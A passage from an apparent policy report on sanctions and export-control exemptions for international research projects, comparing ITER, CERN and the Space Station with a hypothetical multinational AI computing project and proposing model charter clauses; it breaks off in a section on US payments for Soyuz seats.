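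An exemption that covers only projects begun before a cut-off date is hard to apply to AI. A reactor remains the same project for decades, but an AI project trains a new model every year or so, and a bank could argue that each model is a new project. Drafters should define the project by its charter so that models begun after the cut-off still qualify.

Short licences also increase the risk of a gap in authorisation. A ten-year project that depends on six-month licences needs 19 renewals. If each has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance of ten years without a gap is about 38 per cent.

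### The waiver of October 2026

In August 2026 the US Senate passed new sanctions against Russia by 86 votes to 11, according to FDD Action's *Cosponsor Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026). The act provided for tariffs of up to 500 per cent on Russian goods and for measures against countries that buy Russian oil and gas. President Trump signed it in September. On 16 October he waived important parts of it, days before they were due to take effect, as Singh and Ward reported in *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026).

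Trump waived new Russia sanctions through an executive order, *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (White House, 2026). The act let him waive any sanction, restriction or duty if he certified to Congress that this was in the national interest and explained why. Some Democrats had objected in August that this power was too broad and that Trump might use it during talks with President Putin (NOTUS, *Senate Passes Russia Sanctions Bill Championed By Lindsey Graham*). After the waiver, two Democratic members of Congress accused him of doing it to please Putin (Berkowitz, 2026, *Trump waives new Russia sanctions in the "national interests"*).

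Ending the sanctions permanently would have been much harder than waiving them. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) would have let the president waive a measure against Russia without peace or a waiting period. To terminate a measure, the president would have had to certify that Russia had signed a peace agreement and stopped fighting, and Congress would then have had at least 30 days to object.

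If A's sanctions law contained a similar power, A's president could restore C's access to the project in a day. But a waiver is a poor basis for spending 2 billion dollars a year, because the president can withdraw it just as quickly. C would also have little hope of challenging the withdrawal in an American-style court. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) notes that American courts do not review decisions that a statute leaves to the president's discretion, and a judgment about the national interest is probably one of them.

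The introduced bill also contained narrower exemptions that would last as long as the act itself:

- It spared the activities of NASA, the American space agency, which would protect the Space Station without anyone having to show that a particular transaction was civilian.
- It spared work under a bilateral agreement on civil nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia. U.S. Congress' *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), the version that the Senate passed, still cites the law on such agreements, so this exemption probably survived. ITER has its own multilateral agreement and may fall outside it.
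- It let Americans keep using general licences that the Treasury had issued before the act.
- It respected the country's international obligations when foreigners needed to enter the United States, but did not extend this to goods or payments.

Under the last of these, C's engineers could rely on the charter to enter the country, but C could not rely on it to get chips. Drafters of an AI charter should ask for the NASA formula, because a company can easily check whether a transaction is part of a named body's activities.

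### Licence exception GOV

American export controls have their own exemptions, which BIS calls licence exceptions. The exception for governments and international bodies, GOV, is set out in BIS's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The February 2025 text treats international bodies very differently depending on their work and members.

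Exporters may send equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency and Euratom without a licence, but only for nuclear safeguards, meaning inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The exemption therefore does not cover equipment sent to Euratom as a member of ITER.

Another part of GOV covers government agencies in a list of allied countries that also includes Singapore and Taiwan. A civilian international organisation qualifies if all its members are governments on that list. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations, the World Bank and ITER don't, because they have members outside the list. ITER's members include China and Russia. In the four-member project, C's membership alone could disqualify the whole project.

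The rule could also exclude a purely European project. An organisation does not qualify if any of its members is not a national government on the list, and the European Commission is one of EFAI's founders. If EFAI became an international organisation with the EU as a member, it would not qualify on a literal reading, even though each of its seven states probably would on its own. Having the EU as a member gives a charter a stronger position in European courts, so the drafters would have to choose between that advantage and the exemption, or ask BIS to change the rule. The choice will become urgent only if BIS extends its chip licensing to the project's site.

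A project that includes the United States has a better option in GOV, which allows exports that support an American government programme with foreign governments or an international organisation. The agreement for the programme must be in force, and the exporter needs a contract with the responsible department and written permission from its head, naming the items and the recipients. The department that wants the project to succeed would then make a decision that the licensing office would otherwise make. This provision is probably the most useful part of GOV for an AI project, but BIS has restricted the use of licence exceptions for advanced chips, so the project would first have to check whether its hardware qualifies.

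One paragraph of the US export-control rules covers certain space equipment needed at short notice for supply missions to the Space Station. It lists Russia as one of four permitted destinations, but since 2022 other rules have limited which exceptions exporters may use for Russia, so the paragraph does not guarantee that a shipment can go there. An exporter can keep the equipment at a launch site for six months and then request another six. If BIS doesn't contact the exporter within 30 days, the request "is deemed granted".

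If inspectors use GOV to upgrade a computer beyond a set performance level, nationals of certain countries need permission from BIS to use that computer, even remotely. An exemption for a computing project's machines therefore does not automatically cover everyone who works on them.

### When a lawful transaction still fails

Suppose A exempts the project and B's data centre orders a cooling pump. The manufacturer, the carrier, the insurer and two banks all have to agree to take part, and any of them can refuse when it sees that a sanctioned state belongs to the project. A bank might earn a few hundred dollars from the payment, but BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid nearly 9 billion dollars in 2014 for handling transactions that American sanctions forbade. Refusing is often the sensible business decision, even if a bank's lawyers are almost certain that the exemption applies.

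Governments have found this overcompliance hard to counter. In 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company, INSTEX, to settle trade with Iran without sending money through banks that feared American penalties. It was meant to start with food and medicine, which American sanctions largely exempted. It completed one transaction, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023.

An exemption can also allow a transaction but leave too few ways to pay for it. General License 115B allowed nuclear transactions with the listed Russian banks but did not let American banks keep accounts for some of them, or take money from the Russian central bank's accounts in the United States. Payments had to be made another way, through a bank that could still refuse them.

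European payment channels are narrowing too. The July 2026 package barred Europeans from dealing with 33 more Russian banks, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package*. On 23 November the European Commission proposed extending the ban to about 60 more and removing them all from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, as Anadolu Ajansı's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* reported. If an exemption covers the goods but none of the banks, the buyer may be allowed to receive a component but have no way to pay for it.

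Sanctions can also treat contributions to a budget differently from purchases. Under the definitions in Regulation 833/2014, paying the normal price for a good or service is not "financing or financial assistance", but providing one's own funds can be. C's contribution of 2 billion dollars a year is not the price of any particular item. If A's sanctions used the same definition, A's bank could pay C's invoice for a pump and still have to refuse A's contribution to a programme that benefits C. The exemption should therefore mention contributions, refunds and salaries as well as purchases.

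### A model exemption for the four-member project

The charter's members should ask A to pass the exemption before the charter takes effect, while A still wants their signatures. A's law matters most, but B, C and D should each pass a similar exemption. The charter should also oblige each member to keep its exemption in force, so that a later repeal would breach the charter.

> 1. A's sanctions and export controls do not apply to the following activities of covered persons under the charter: providing computing time at B's site for work that the Council has approved as civilian; supplying spare parts and maintenance for that site; exchanging safety and security information; employing staff there; and making or receiving the charter's payments.

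This paragraph works like an EU exception because researchers could not apply for permission every time they start a job on the machines. It covers only activities at B's site or in support of the site, where the project can record what each member runs and stop it. Defining the work by the site and the Council's approval avoids some of the trouble caused by the undefined term in Regulation 833/2014. The Council still has to judge what is civilian, but it can do so for each programme of work before C begins.

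> 2. A shall license the export of chips to another member's territory, and the release of a copy of model weights, if the recipient accepts the safeguards in Annex 2.

The exemption here is a derogation, because A can't take back weights and would struggle to recover chips. Under EU derogations, an authority "may" authorise a transaction. The word "shall" entitles C to a licence if C meets the conditions, so A's negotiators will probably try to change it.

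> 3. Covered persons are the project, its members, the institutes and companies in Annex 3, and the staff they assign to the project. If A later sanctions one of them, the exemption continues for that person's work under the charter unless the sanctions order expressly ends it. The exemption never covers armed forces or intelligence services.

The second sentence deals with the gap in the EU's asset freezes, where one new listing can undo the protection in the trade rules. A can still exclude an institute, but an official must do so deliberately rather than by accident in a list of 218 names. The last sentence does not exclude military contractors, because many universities and most large cloud companies have some military contracts, and excluding them all would leave C with few institutes to send.

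> 4. The project may certify that a transaction falls under paragraph 1. An official whom A appoints may object within five working days. After that, anyone who relies on the certificate in good faith commits no offence under A's law, even if the certificate is wrong.

A bank would no longer have to interpret the exemption alone, as it must under an EU exception or a general licence. The risk of a mistake would move from the bank to A, which would have had five days to prevent the mistake. One certificate could cover a year of recurring payments, such as salaries.

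> 5. The members shall pay in B's currency into an account at B's central bank, with a reserve account at a bank in D. Each year, A's treasury shall confirm to both banks that they may accept the payments.

A central bank has no customers in A, so it is less likely than a commercial bank to refuse lawful payments. Using B's currency keeps most payments away from A's banks. C could also keep half a year's contribution, 1 billion dollars, in the account in advance, so that the project could pay its staff and suppliers during a dispute. That would expose C's money to any asset freeze by B, so C might reasonably ask B to promise not to freeze it.

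> 6. The exemption lasts as long as the charter. A may end it with twelve months' notice. A may suspend it immediately for a covered person, for up to 90 days, if A shows the Council evidence that this person has used the project's models or machines for military purposes. Later sanctions and export controls apply to the project only if they name it.

Twelve months is enough to finish most training runs and to negotiate a replacement. The power of suspension covers only the person concerned, so a suspicion about one institute in C doesn't stop the whole project. A's parliament can override the final sentence with a clear enough statute, but the sentence would stop a general ban on technology exports from applying to the project unnoticed.

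If A sanctioned C in year three with this exemption in force, C's researchers could continue to use their 20,000 chips in B, and C could continue to pay. C would receive no chips at home and no new weights without a licence. A could present this to its voters as a tough measure, since it would stop C from getting chips and weights that C could keep.

### Why legislators might spare fusion and refuse frontier AI

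Legislators have often exempted civil nuclear work out of self-interest. When the EU adopted its sanctions, several member states ran Soviet-designed reactors that needed Russian fuel or parts, and a ban could have made those reactors less safe. ITER needed components that Russia had promised to build. In the four-member project, C contributes money and researchers, which A could replace more easily than ITER could replace a half-built component. A's parliament would see most of the benefit as going to C.

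Fusion also has little immediate military value, and nobody can copy a reactor. A frontier model that writes software for a hospital can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and the American government stopped foreign access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026 partly over such fears. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience checking for diverted material, but no international body has comparable experience checking how a state uses a model. A would therefore rely on the project's own records.

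Even the nuclear exemptions have opponents. The *Rosatom Energy Sanctions Compliance and Unified Enforcement Act*, a U.S. House bill, would make it American policy to end reliance on Russia's nuclear industry. As that reliance falls, the United States has less self-interest in keeping an exemption, and legislators who tolerated one for fuel may see no reason to extend it to a new technology.

The best reply is that C may be harder to observe if it is cut off. While C's researchers work on machines in B, the project can see what they train and can share warnings about dangerous behaviour in its models. If A forces them out, C can spend its 2 billion dollars a year on its own laboratory, with no partners watching. This argument is strongest if C could build a capable model alone. If C has no other source of chips, A's legislators can answer that exclusion would slow C down, which may be what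 they want.

A's parliament is therefore more likely to accept parts of paragraph 1 than the whole exemption. Safety information and spare parts for B's site are the easiest to defend, because they also protect A's own investment. Computing time for C is harder to defend, and copies of weights are harder still. If parliament accepted only the safety information and spare parts, the machines would keep running for A, B and D, but C would have no reason to keep paying for a fifth of them.

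## ITER and Russia since 2022

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, ITER has depended on exemptions like these. The reactor is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, away from the walls while atomic nuclei fuse. Construction in southern France began in 2010. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026) puts the construction cost at 18 to 22 billion euros and expects the plant to be ready by 2039 to run on deuterium and tritium, the forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily.

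### Russia's share and the rules on leaving

Russia and the other five non-European members each bear 9.1 per cent of the cost, and Euratom bears the remaining 45 per cent or so. On the EPRS estimate, Russia's share of construction is between 1.6 and 2 billion euros, roughly what C would pay the AI project in a year. Russia provides most of this as equipment. According to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, Russia has to develop, make and deliver 25 systems. They include electrical switchgear, gyrotrons that heat the plasma with microwaves, panels for the reactor's inner wall and one of its six ring-shaped magnets.

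Russia has the same rights to the project's information and intellectual property as Euratom, which contributes five times as much. Article 10 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* requires equal treatment of all members.

The agreement has no clause for expelling a member, and Russia could block an amendment that added one. Even if the invasion counted as a material breach of the agreement, China and India would have to agree to expel Russia. The ITER Council cannot give Russia's components to another manufacturer without Russia's consent.

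Since October 2017, any member except the host has been able to withdraw by giving notice, which takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The agreement names Euratom as the host, although the site is in France. Euratom therefore cannot withdraw this way, and it cannot remove Russia either. The seven members could end the agreement together, but that would need Russia's consent. The restriction on the host protects the other members, who are paying for more than half of a reactor that would stay in France if Euratom left.

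Europe will also need Russia's vote within ten years to extend the ITER agreement. The agreement runs until October 2042 and normally reserves its last five years for shutting down the reactor. The shutdown would therefore begin in 2037, about two years before the plant is ready for deuterium and tritium. The Council can extend the agreement by up to ten years, but only by a unanimous decision made by October 2036. Any member could block the extension, which would limit the reactor to a few years of full operation at most.

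### The magnet coil

The heaviest Russian component is poloidal field coil 1, a nine-metre ring that will sit at the top of the reactor and help shape the plasma. Some ITER reports give its weight as about 160 tonnes and others as about 200. The coil passed its factory tests at the Sredne-Nevsky Shipyard in St Petersburg in March 2022, a month after the invasion. Petrov announced in *Smallest poloidal field coil ready for shipment* (2022) that Russian companies could begin preparing it for shipment to France.

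The exemption for civil nuclear research allowed Europe to import the coil, which was due to leave in May, but ITER could not find a ship to carry it. White & Case's *United States Imposes Additional Sanctions and Enforces Export Controls Targeting Russia* notes that the EU had barred Russian vessels from its ports from 16 April.

In July 2022, Leonardo Biagioni of Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, said some Russian shipments were suspended because nobody had found a way to move them. Biagioni expected that sanctions would "most likely" delay the project, according to Science|Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022). An ITER spokesman answered that the conflict had had "remarkably little effect".

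The coil finally left the shipyard on 1 November and was loaded onto a transport vessel at the nearby port of Bronka, according to ITER's *The top ring is on its way* (2022). *Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project* (2022) put the expected voyage to Marseille at two weeks. The coil arrived on 9 January 2023, nearly ten weeks after it left the yard, and reached the construction site on 10 February (ITER, 2023). ITER's account gives no reason for the slow voyage, so it is unclear whether sanctions contributed.

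The coil reached France about seven months later than if it had left in May, and ITER then put it into storage. The spokesman had told Science|Business in November that the project would not install the coil for a few years, so the late departure would not delay the project as a whole. Russian electrical equipment kept arriving by land throughout 2022, some of it weeks late.

Without ITER's sanctions exemption, the Russian parts might not have arrived. Science|Business reported that in March 2022 sanctions disrupted shipments from a Moscow supplier to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company developing its own reactor. The exemption kept Russian deliveries to ITER lawful, but shipowners were still reluctant to carry them.

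### Delays from sanctions and from other causes

In November 2022 the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, warned that Russia's role could cause further delays and higher costs. ITER disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. Fusion for Energy replied that it could not yet quantify the effect on schedule or cost. Two years later ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, acknowledged problems with administration and with shipping components but said they had not affected how the members carried out the project, according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024).

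Biagioni had also warned that the war was raising the price of energy and raw materials, and that ITER would probably have to slow down to stay within its budget. Europe would have faced these higher prices even if Russia had left the project, so they should not count as a cost of keeping Russia in.

ITER has fallen well behind schedule, mostly for reasons unrelated to sanctions. The 2016 plan called for a first test in 2025 and full fusion power by 2035. By late 2022, ITER's spokesman considered the 2025 date increasingly unlikely because of the pandemic and delays in construction and manufacturing. ITER now plans to start running on deuterium and tritium in 2039.

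| Cause | What happened | Known effect on the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on transport | The coil left about six months late; land deliveries were weeks late | None, according to ITER |
| Wartime prices | Energy and materials cost more | Further delay likely, according to Biagioni; no figure |
| Pandemic | Shutdowns slowed the work | Helped to make the 2025 test unrealistic |
| Manufacturing faults | Welding problems in the vacuum vessel; corrosion in cooling pipes | Risk of further delay; repairs needed |

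The Russian coil will sit above the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma. One of the vessel's European sections reached the site only in May 2026, according to Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025*, more than three years after the coil. Even if the coil had left St Petersburg on time, it would probably have spent those years in storage.

### Money, staff and sanctioned suppliers

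Because Russia contributes equipment, ITER didn't have to buy the coil. Each member works through its own agency, so Russia could pay its manufacturers at home and no Western bank had to send them money. This helped because the United States had sanctioned the shipyard in April 2022, seven months before the coil left. Ship Technology's *US sanctions United Shipbuilding Corporation* lists it among the subsidiaries of a group that builds Russian warships, and OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* shows it as a blocked entity. An American company would have needed a licence to buy the coil from the yard. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, also marks as sanctioned the Rosatom institute that developed the coil's main technology.

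Russia also owes annual cash contributions. In its reply to the auditors, Fusion for Energy said it understood that Russia would do its utmost to "find a solution" for both the equipment and the cash. This suggests that the usual payment methods had become unreliable. It is unclear how promptly Russia has paid since then.

Russian engineers still work alongside Europeans at the site, Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports. Under the ITER agreement, the organisation is to take members' contributions into account when it distributes posts, and staff may not take instructions from any government. Euratom hosts the Russian engineers at ITER, but according to Andersen (2026), in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*, the EU has closed Euratom's own research programme and Horizon Europe to Russia.

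### From the question in Parliament to the Kurchatov agreement

In May 2025 three members of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party asked what the Commission would do to end Russia's participation. According to KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, they noted that the Commission's plan to end dependence on Russian energy did not mention fusion. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, one of the three, Teodorescu Måwe (2025), called Russia's full membership deeply problematic but conceded that excluding one party would in practice endanger the whole project.

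Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen confirmed in July that the EU could not exclude Russia from ITER. He said that only Moscow could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised", according to a Euractiv summary on Ground News (2025). The claim of minimised influence is hard to reconcile with the ITER agreement, which gives Russia equal rights to information and a veto over the choice of director-general, the total budget and the admission of new members.

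Contacts grew closer in 2026. On 4 June, Barabaschi signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, the Russian nuclear research centre that built the first tokamak in 1954. It covers joint research, exchanges of scientific information and training for young scientists, according to ITER (2026). The institute also gave him an honorary doctorate on the same trip. The ITER Council must unanimously approve cooperation with outside bodies, but this rule may not apply to an institute from a member state.

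The institute's president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, signed for the Russian side. Lursoft's *Lists of sanctions* shows that the United Kingdom has sanctioned Kovalchuk since September 2022, though British sanctions do not bind ITER. The institute, which OpenSanctions groups with some of its branches, is on a US export restriction list and on EU, Swiss, Japanese and Ukrainian lists. Such listings may restrict only trade in certain goods, so they do not necessarily prohibit joint physics research, but they require checking each exchange of equipment or technical know-how.

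A Kurchatov delegation came to France on 15 July 2026 to discuss joint work on sudden losses of plasma control and on training tokamak operators. The next day Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site with a 20-person delegation (ITER, 2026). The EU put Falkov on its sanctions list in its ninth package in December 2022, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *New EU sanctions hit Russian ministers, MPs, governors, military, artists*. People on this list may not enter the Union, according to an EU statement carried by IEU Monitoring. If Falkov was still listed in July 2026, France must have used an exemption, most likely the one that EU travel bans generally include for states that have to admit a listed person as host of an intergovernmental organisation.

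Jørgensen visited the ITER site on 7 September and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). Two days later, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described Europe's reliance on Russian expertise at ITER as a dilemma for Brussels. In November, Jørgensen ruled out any return to Russian energy, whatever the outcome of the American-led peace talks (Euronews, *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks*, 2026), but Russia's place in ITER did not change.

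### The argument over the exemption

*The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026), written for the Ukrainian non-governmental organisation DiXi Group, sets out the critics' case against Russia's participation in ITER. Lapenko argues that Russian institutes gain knowledge of superconductors, cooling systems and radiation-resistant materials, and that some of this knowledge has military uses. Lapenko adds that institutes linked to Kurchatov also work for Russia's defence sector, and that ITER's immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. Lapenko accepts that CERN has different rules, but argues that its decision to end cooperation with Russian institutions shows that the main thing Europe lacks is political will.

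The concern about military use is reasonable. *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Rosatom's part in making nuclear and conventional weapons. Rosatom also built a factory in Glazov that can produce 30 tonnes of superconductors a year for ITER's components, according to Harici, and that capacity stays in Russia. But Lapenko names only fields of technology, not a particular design that Russia has taken from ITER and put into a weapon. Russia also supplied much of the expertise itself, so it is hard to tell how much it has learned from its partners.

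The other members cannot expel Russia, however much they want to, because the ITER agreement has no expulsion clause. But the EU wrote the sanctions exemption for Russian deliveries and could repeal it. Jørgensen's answer that only Moscow can end Russia's membership therefore does not explain why the EU keeps the exemption. ITER's management could also have declined the Kurchatov agreement, since nothing in the ITER agreement appears to require it. Lapenko is right that Europe and ITER have more choice than the membership rules suggest.

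Defenders of the exemption reply that repealing it would mainly hurt Europe. Russia would keep its vote and its rights to information, while the reactor would lack parts that Russian factories designed and made for it. Another manufacturer might need years to replace them, and Russia could refuse to let the Council reassign the work. Jan Panek, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament in January 2026 that ITER was still the core of the EU's fusion effort (Agence Europe, *According to European Commission, regulatory framework for nuclear fusion*).

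Anatoly Krasilnikov, the head of Russia's ITER agency, made a similar argument to TASS, saying that a country that withdraws would have to develop a reactor alone, at enormous cost, and would isolate its researchers. Krasilnikov has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the cost would be high for any member. The US Senate tried and failed to pull the United States out of ITER in 2014 and 2015.

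The case for the exemption is strongest for parts Russia has yet to deliver. The coil is already in France, and Russia could not easily take it back. As more of the 25 systems arrive, Europe will depend less on new deliveries, though it may still need Russian spare parts and engineers who know the equipment. The EU could then narrow the exemption to those needs with much less disruption to the project than in 2022.

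### What carries over to an AI project

The EU's exemption mostly allowed Europe to receive goods from the sanctioned state. Once the coil was in France, Europe had it whatever happened next. In the AI project, the sanctioned state would receive the most valuable products, which is much harder to defend to voters than accepting a coil.

C could also copy any weights it received, which Europe could not do with a magnet. ITER does share things that members can copy, such as designs and test results, but a state needs factories, specialists and many years to use them. C would need only enough chips to run the model.

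The two projects also differ in timing. When the EU exempted ITER from its sanctions on Russia in 2022, the project did not expect full fusion power until 2035, so the reactor could hardly affect the war in Ukraine. In the four-member project, a model finished in year two could help C's army plan operations or attack networks in year three, when A imposes its sanctions. In considering the exemption, A's legislators would have to judge what C could do with the model that month.

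ITER could also tolerate the coil's late arrival because nobody needed it yet. If C lost its computing time for seven months, it would miss about 1.2 billion dollars' worth of access, and the other members might have trained a new model without it by the time it returned. Spare parts would be even more urgent. An AI project should therefore choose carriers and insurers before any dispute and keep spare parts at B's site.

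Russia's strongest protection has been that ITER needs its components. C, which contributes money and researchers, has no comparable protection. The charter could have C supply equipment too, but many companies sell transformers and cooling pumps, so supplying those would hardly make C indispensable. Specialised software might be harder to replace, but C would lose most of its leverage once the others had a copy. If C could make advanced chips, supplying them would give it real leverage.

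Contributions in kind would still help with payments. If C provided half of its 2 billion dollars a year as equipment and staff, it could pay its manufacturers and engineers at home, and a block on bank transfers would stop only the other half. The equipment would still need a carrier willing to ship it and an exemption from A's import restrictions, and from B's if B had any.

The four members could copy ITER's membership rules almost word for word, but C would gain less from them than Russia has. A rule against expulsion would preserve C's vote and perhaps its right to information, but A could still use export controls to cut off C's computing time. The rule that bars the host from withdrawing suits AI less well than fusion. Nobody can move a half-built tokamak, but B's chips will be out of date within a few years, and the project could install their replacements in another member's territory.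 The charter could therefore let B withdraw with two years' notice, long enough to finish any training run in progress and build the next cluster elsewhere.

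## What happened at CERN, the Space Station and SESAME

ITER's members had no way to remove Russia, but CERN could end its cooperation with Russia because Russia was never a member state. On the International Space Station, an American law barred payments to Russia, but NASA needed Russian spacecraft, so Congress kept making exceptions. At SESAME, a research laboratory in Jordan, banking sanctions stopped Iran from paying money it had pledged, although Iran remained a member.

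### How CERN let its agreement with Russia lapse

Russia took part in CERN as an observer and under a cooperation agreement signed in 2019. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the agreement ran for five years and then renewed itself for another five, unless one side gave written notice at least six months before it expired. CERN could therefore let the agreement expire without accusing Russia of a breach or arguing that circumstances had changed. CERN's founding convention lets its Council, made up of the member states, exclude a member by a two-thirds vote, but only for failing to meet its obligations under that convention. Invading Ukraine was not obviously such a failure, so Russia would have had a much better defence if it had been a member.

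The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion, and barred new collaborations. Later that month it endorsed the management's decision to suspend exchanges of funds, materials and staff. In practice the break was gradual, since people already working on the experiments continued. In April, Mnich (2022), in *CERN Status and News*, told the experiments' funders that moving money from Russia was complicated but still possible. In June the Council declared that it intended to end its agreement with Russia at the expiry date, but it kept the option to reconsider if the war ended.

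The final vote came on 15 December 2023. The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reports that in a secret ballot 17 of the 23 member states voted to end the agreement with Russia, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. Ending it required two thirds of all members, or 16 votes, so two more abstentions would have renewed it until 2029. Instead it ended on 30 November 2024, along with the separate agreements covering Russian institutes' work on each experiment, as CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) records.

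No sanctions law required CERN to end its cooperation with Russia. Sanctions restricted particular goods and payments, and CERN could have complied with them while keeping the agreement. CERN had cut off a country only once before, Yugoslavia in 1992, following a UN Security Council resolution. In 2023 the member states made the decision without such a resolution, and Russia's foreign ministry called it politically motivated, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

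### CERN's researchers, costs and equipment

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked with CERN before the invasion, several hundred of them from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), which has its own agreement. CERN decided who had to leave based on employer, not nationality, so a Russian physicist employed by a German university could stay. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States that let them continue. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

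Some of those affected had signed statements against the Russian government, which made going home dangerous. The Geneva Observer's sources said that 55 scientists were "mission critical" for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator. CERN's own count, given by Mnich (2023) in *CERN Status and News*, was slightly different: 55 people living near the laboratory would face real difficulties if they had to return to Russia, 18 of them from JINR. Most of the 55 also belonged to a larger group, equal to 80 full-time posts, who were essential to running the experiments.

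CERN could afford the loss of Russian money. Russia had been paying 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, 4.4 per cent of the budget for running the experiments, and CERN asked other funders to cover it. CERN also took over 40 million francs' worth of work on the accelerator's upgrade that partners had promised in kind, and collaborators shared out another 19.8 million francs' worth of detector upgrades, some of which had been due from Belarus and JINR. By comparison, CERN's total budget is more than 1.2 billion francs a year, according to Sperlich (2024), in *CERN*.

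Equipment that Russian groups had built and understood best caused more trouble. ALICE, one of the four large experiments, switched off two subsystems in 2024 that mainly Russian specialists had operated. It could not switch off FT0, a detector that registers the exact moment of a collision, because ALICE cannot collect data without it. Russian institutions had supplied FT0 but never its full specifications. A Polish team therefore had to reverse engineer it, recreate its source code and build working copies of its systems, as Science in Poland's *Poland emerges as key player in CERN's ALICE experiment after Russia's exit* describes. Krystian Rosłon, a physicist who helps to run ALICE, said that some of the departing Russians had wanted to share their knowledge and some had not.

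CERN had nearly three years to prepare for this, but an AI project that relied on one member's software or cooling controls might have only a weekend. Such a project should require complete documentation and source code when a member delivers a system, because the member still wants its partners to accept it then.

CERN also lost computing capacity. The experiments process their data on a worldwide grid of computing centres, and the Russian centres left the grid when the agreement ended. The grid's managers could not forbid the experiments from using spare Russian machines informally, but strongly discouraged it (CERN, 2024). For ALICE, Piano (2024) found that the other centres' pledges for that year were sufficient even without Russia and JINR, presumably in part because the experiment was collecting about 40 per cent less heavy-ion data than projected. CERN could lose a few centres because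 many others did the same work, whereas the four-member AI project has all its chips in B.

### Why CERN kept the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research

JINR is in Dubna, north of Moscow, and has long been a Russian-led counterpart to CERN. It has 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, and is legally an intergovernmental organisation separate from the Russian state. Its agreement with CERN dates from 2010 and also renews automatically every five years.

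In June 2024, 13 of CERN's 23 members voted to end that agreement too, three short of the two thirds they needed, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records this as a decision "not to terminate". A self-renewing agreement continues if a vote to end it fails, so every abstention helps the partner. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the exclusion.

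CERN's spokesman justified the exception by saying that JINR, like CERN, is internationally organised. Critics reply that it is international mainly in name. Physics Today cites public records showing that nearly 80 per cent of JINR's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’ in Russia’s military efforts* (2026) describes a 2026 report in which the particle physicist Tetiana Berger-Hrynova, who was born in Ukraine and works in France, argued that JINR scientists had helped to make Dubna a centre of Russia's arms industry through dual-use research and training. Ukraine had put sanctions on JINR in August 2025. The evidence about money and staff favours the critics, but CERN's members had to vote on an agreement with a separate legal body, and too few were willing to treat that body as equivalent to Russia.

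The exception for JINR is limited. JINR lost its observer status in March 2022, CERN starts no new projects with it, and only people with existing contracts can keep them. Under CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR*, these contracts can run until 27 January 2030, when the renewed agreement next expires. Physics World counted 321 JINR scientists associated with CERN in April 2026. JINR also still contributes computing capacity to the grid, including about 10 per cent of what CMS, another of the large experiments, needs from its main regional centres, according to JINR (2025).

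Some physicists had hoped that colleagues from other Russian institutes could stay at CERN by taking a second post at JINR. CERN's ban on new contracts made this hard, and Moscow also blocked it. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the Kurchatov Institute president who later signed the agreement with ITER, forbade his institute's staff to take such posts. He called the return of Russian specialists from CERN a "gift", Meduza reports. Even when a charter protects individual researchers from their partners' sanctions, their own government can still recall them.

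### American payments for Soyuz seats

The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European states run the International Space Station together. In 2000 Congress passed the Iran Nonproliferation Act to discourage Russian organisations from helping Iran build missiles and other weapons. One section barred the US government from making "extraordinary payments" to the Russian space agency for the station, in cash or in kind, unless the president certified that Russia was working to stop this help to Iran. Contracts already in force at the start of 1999 could continue.

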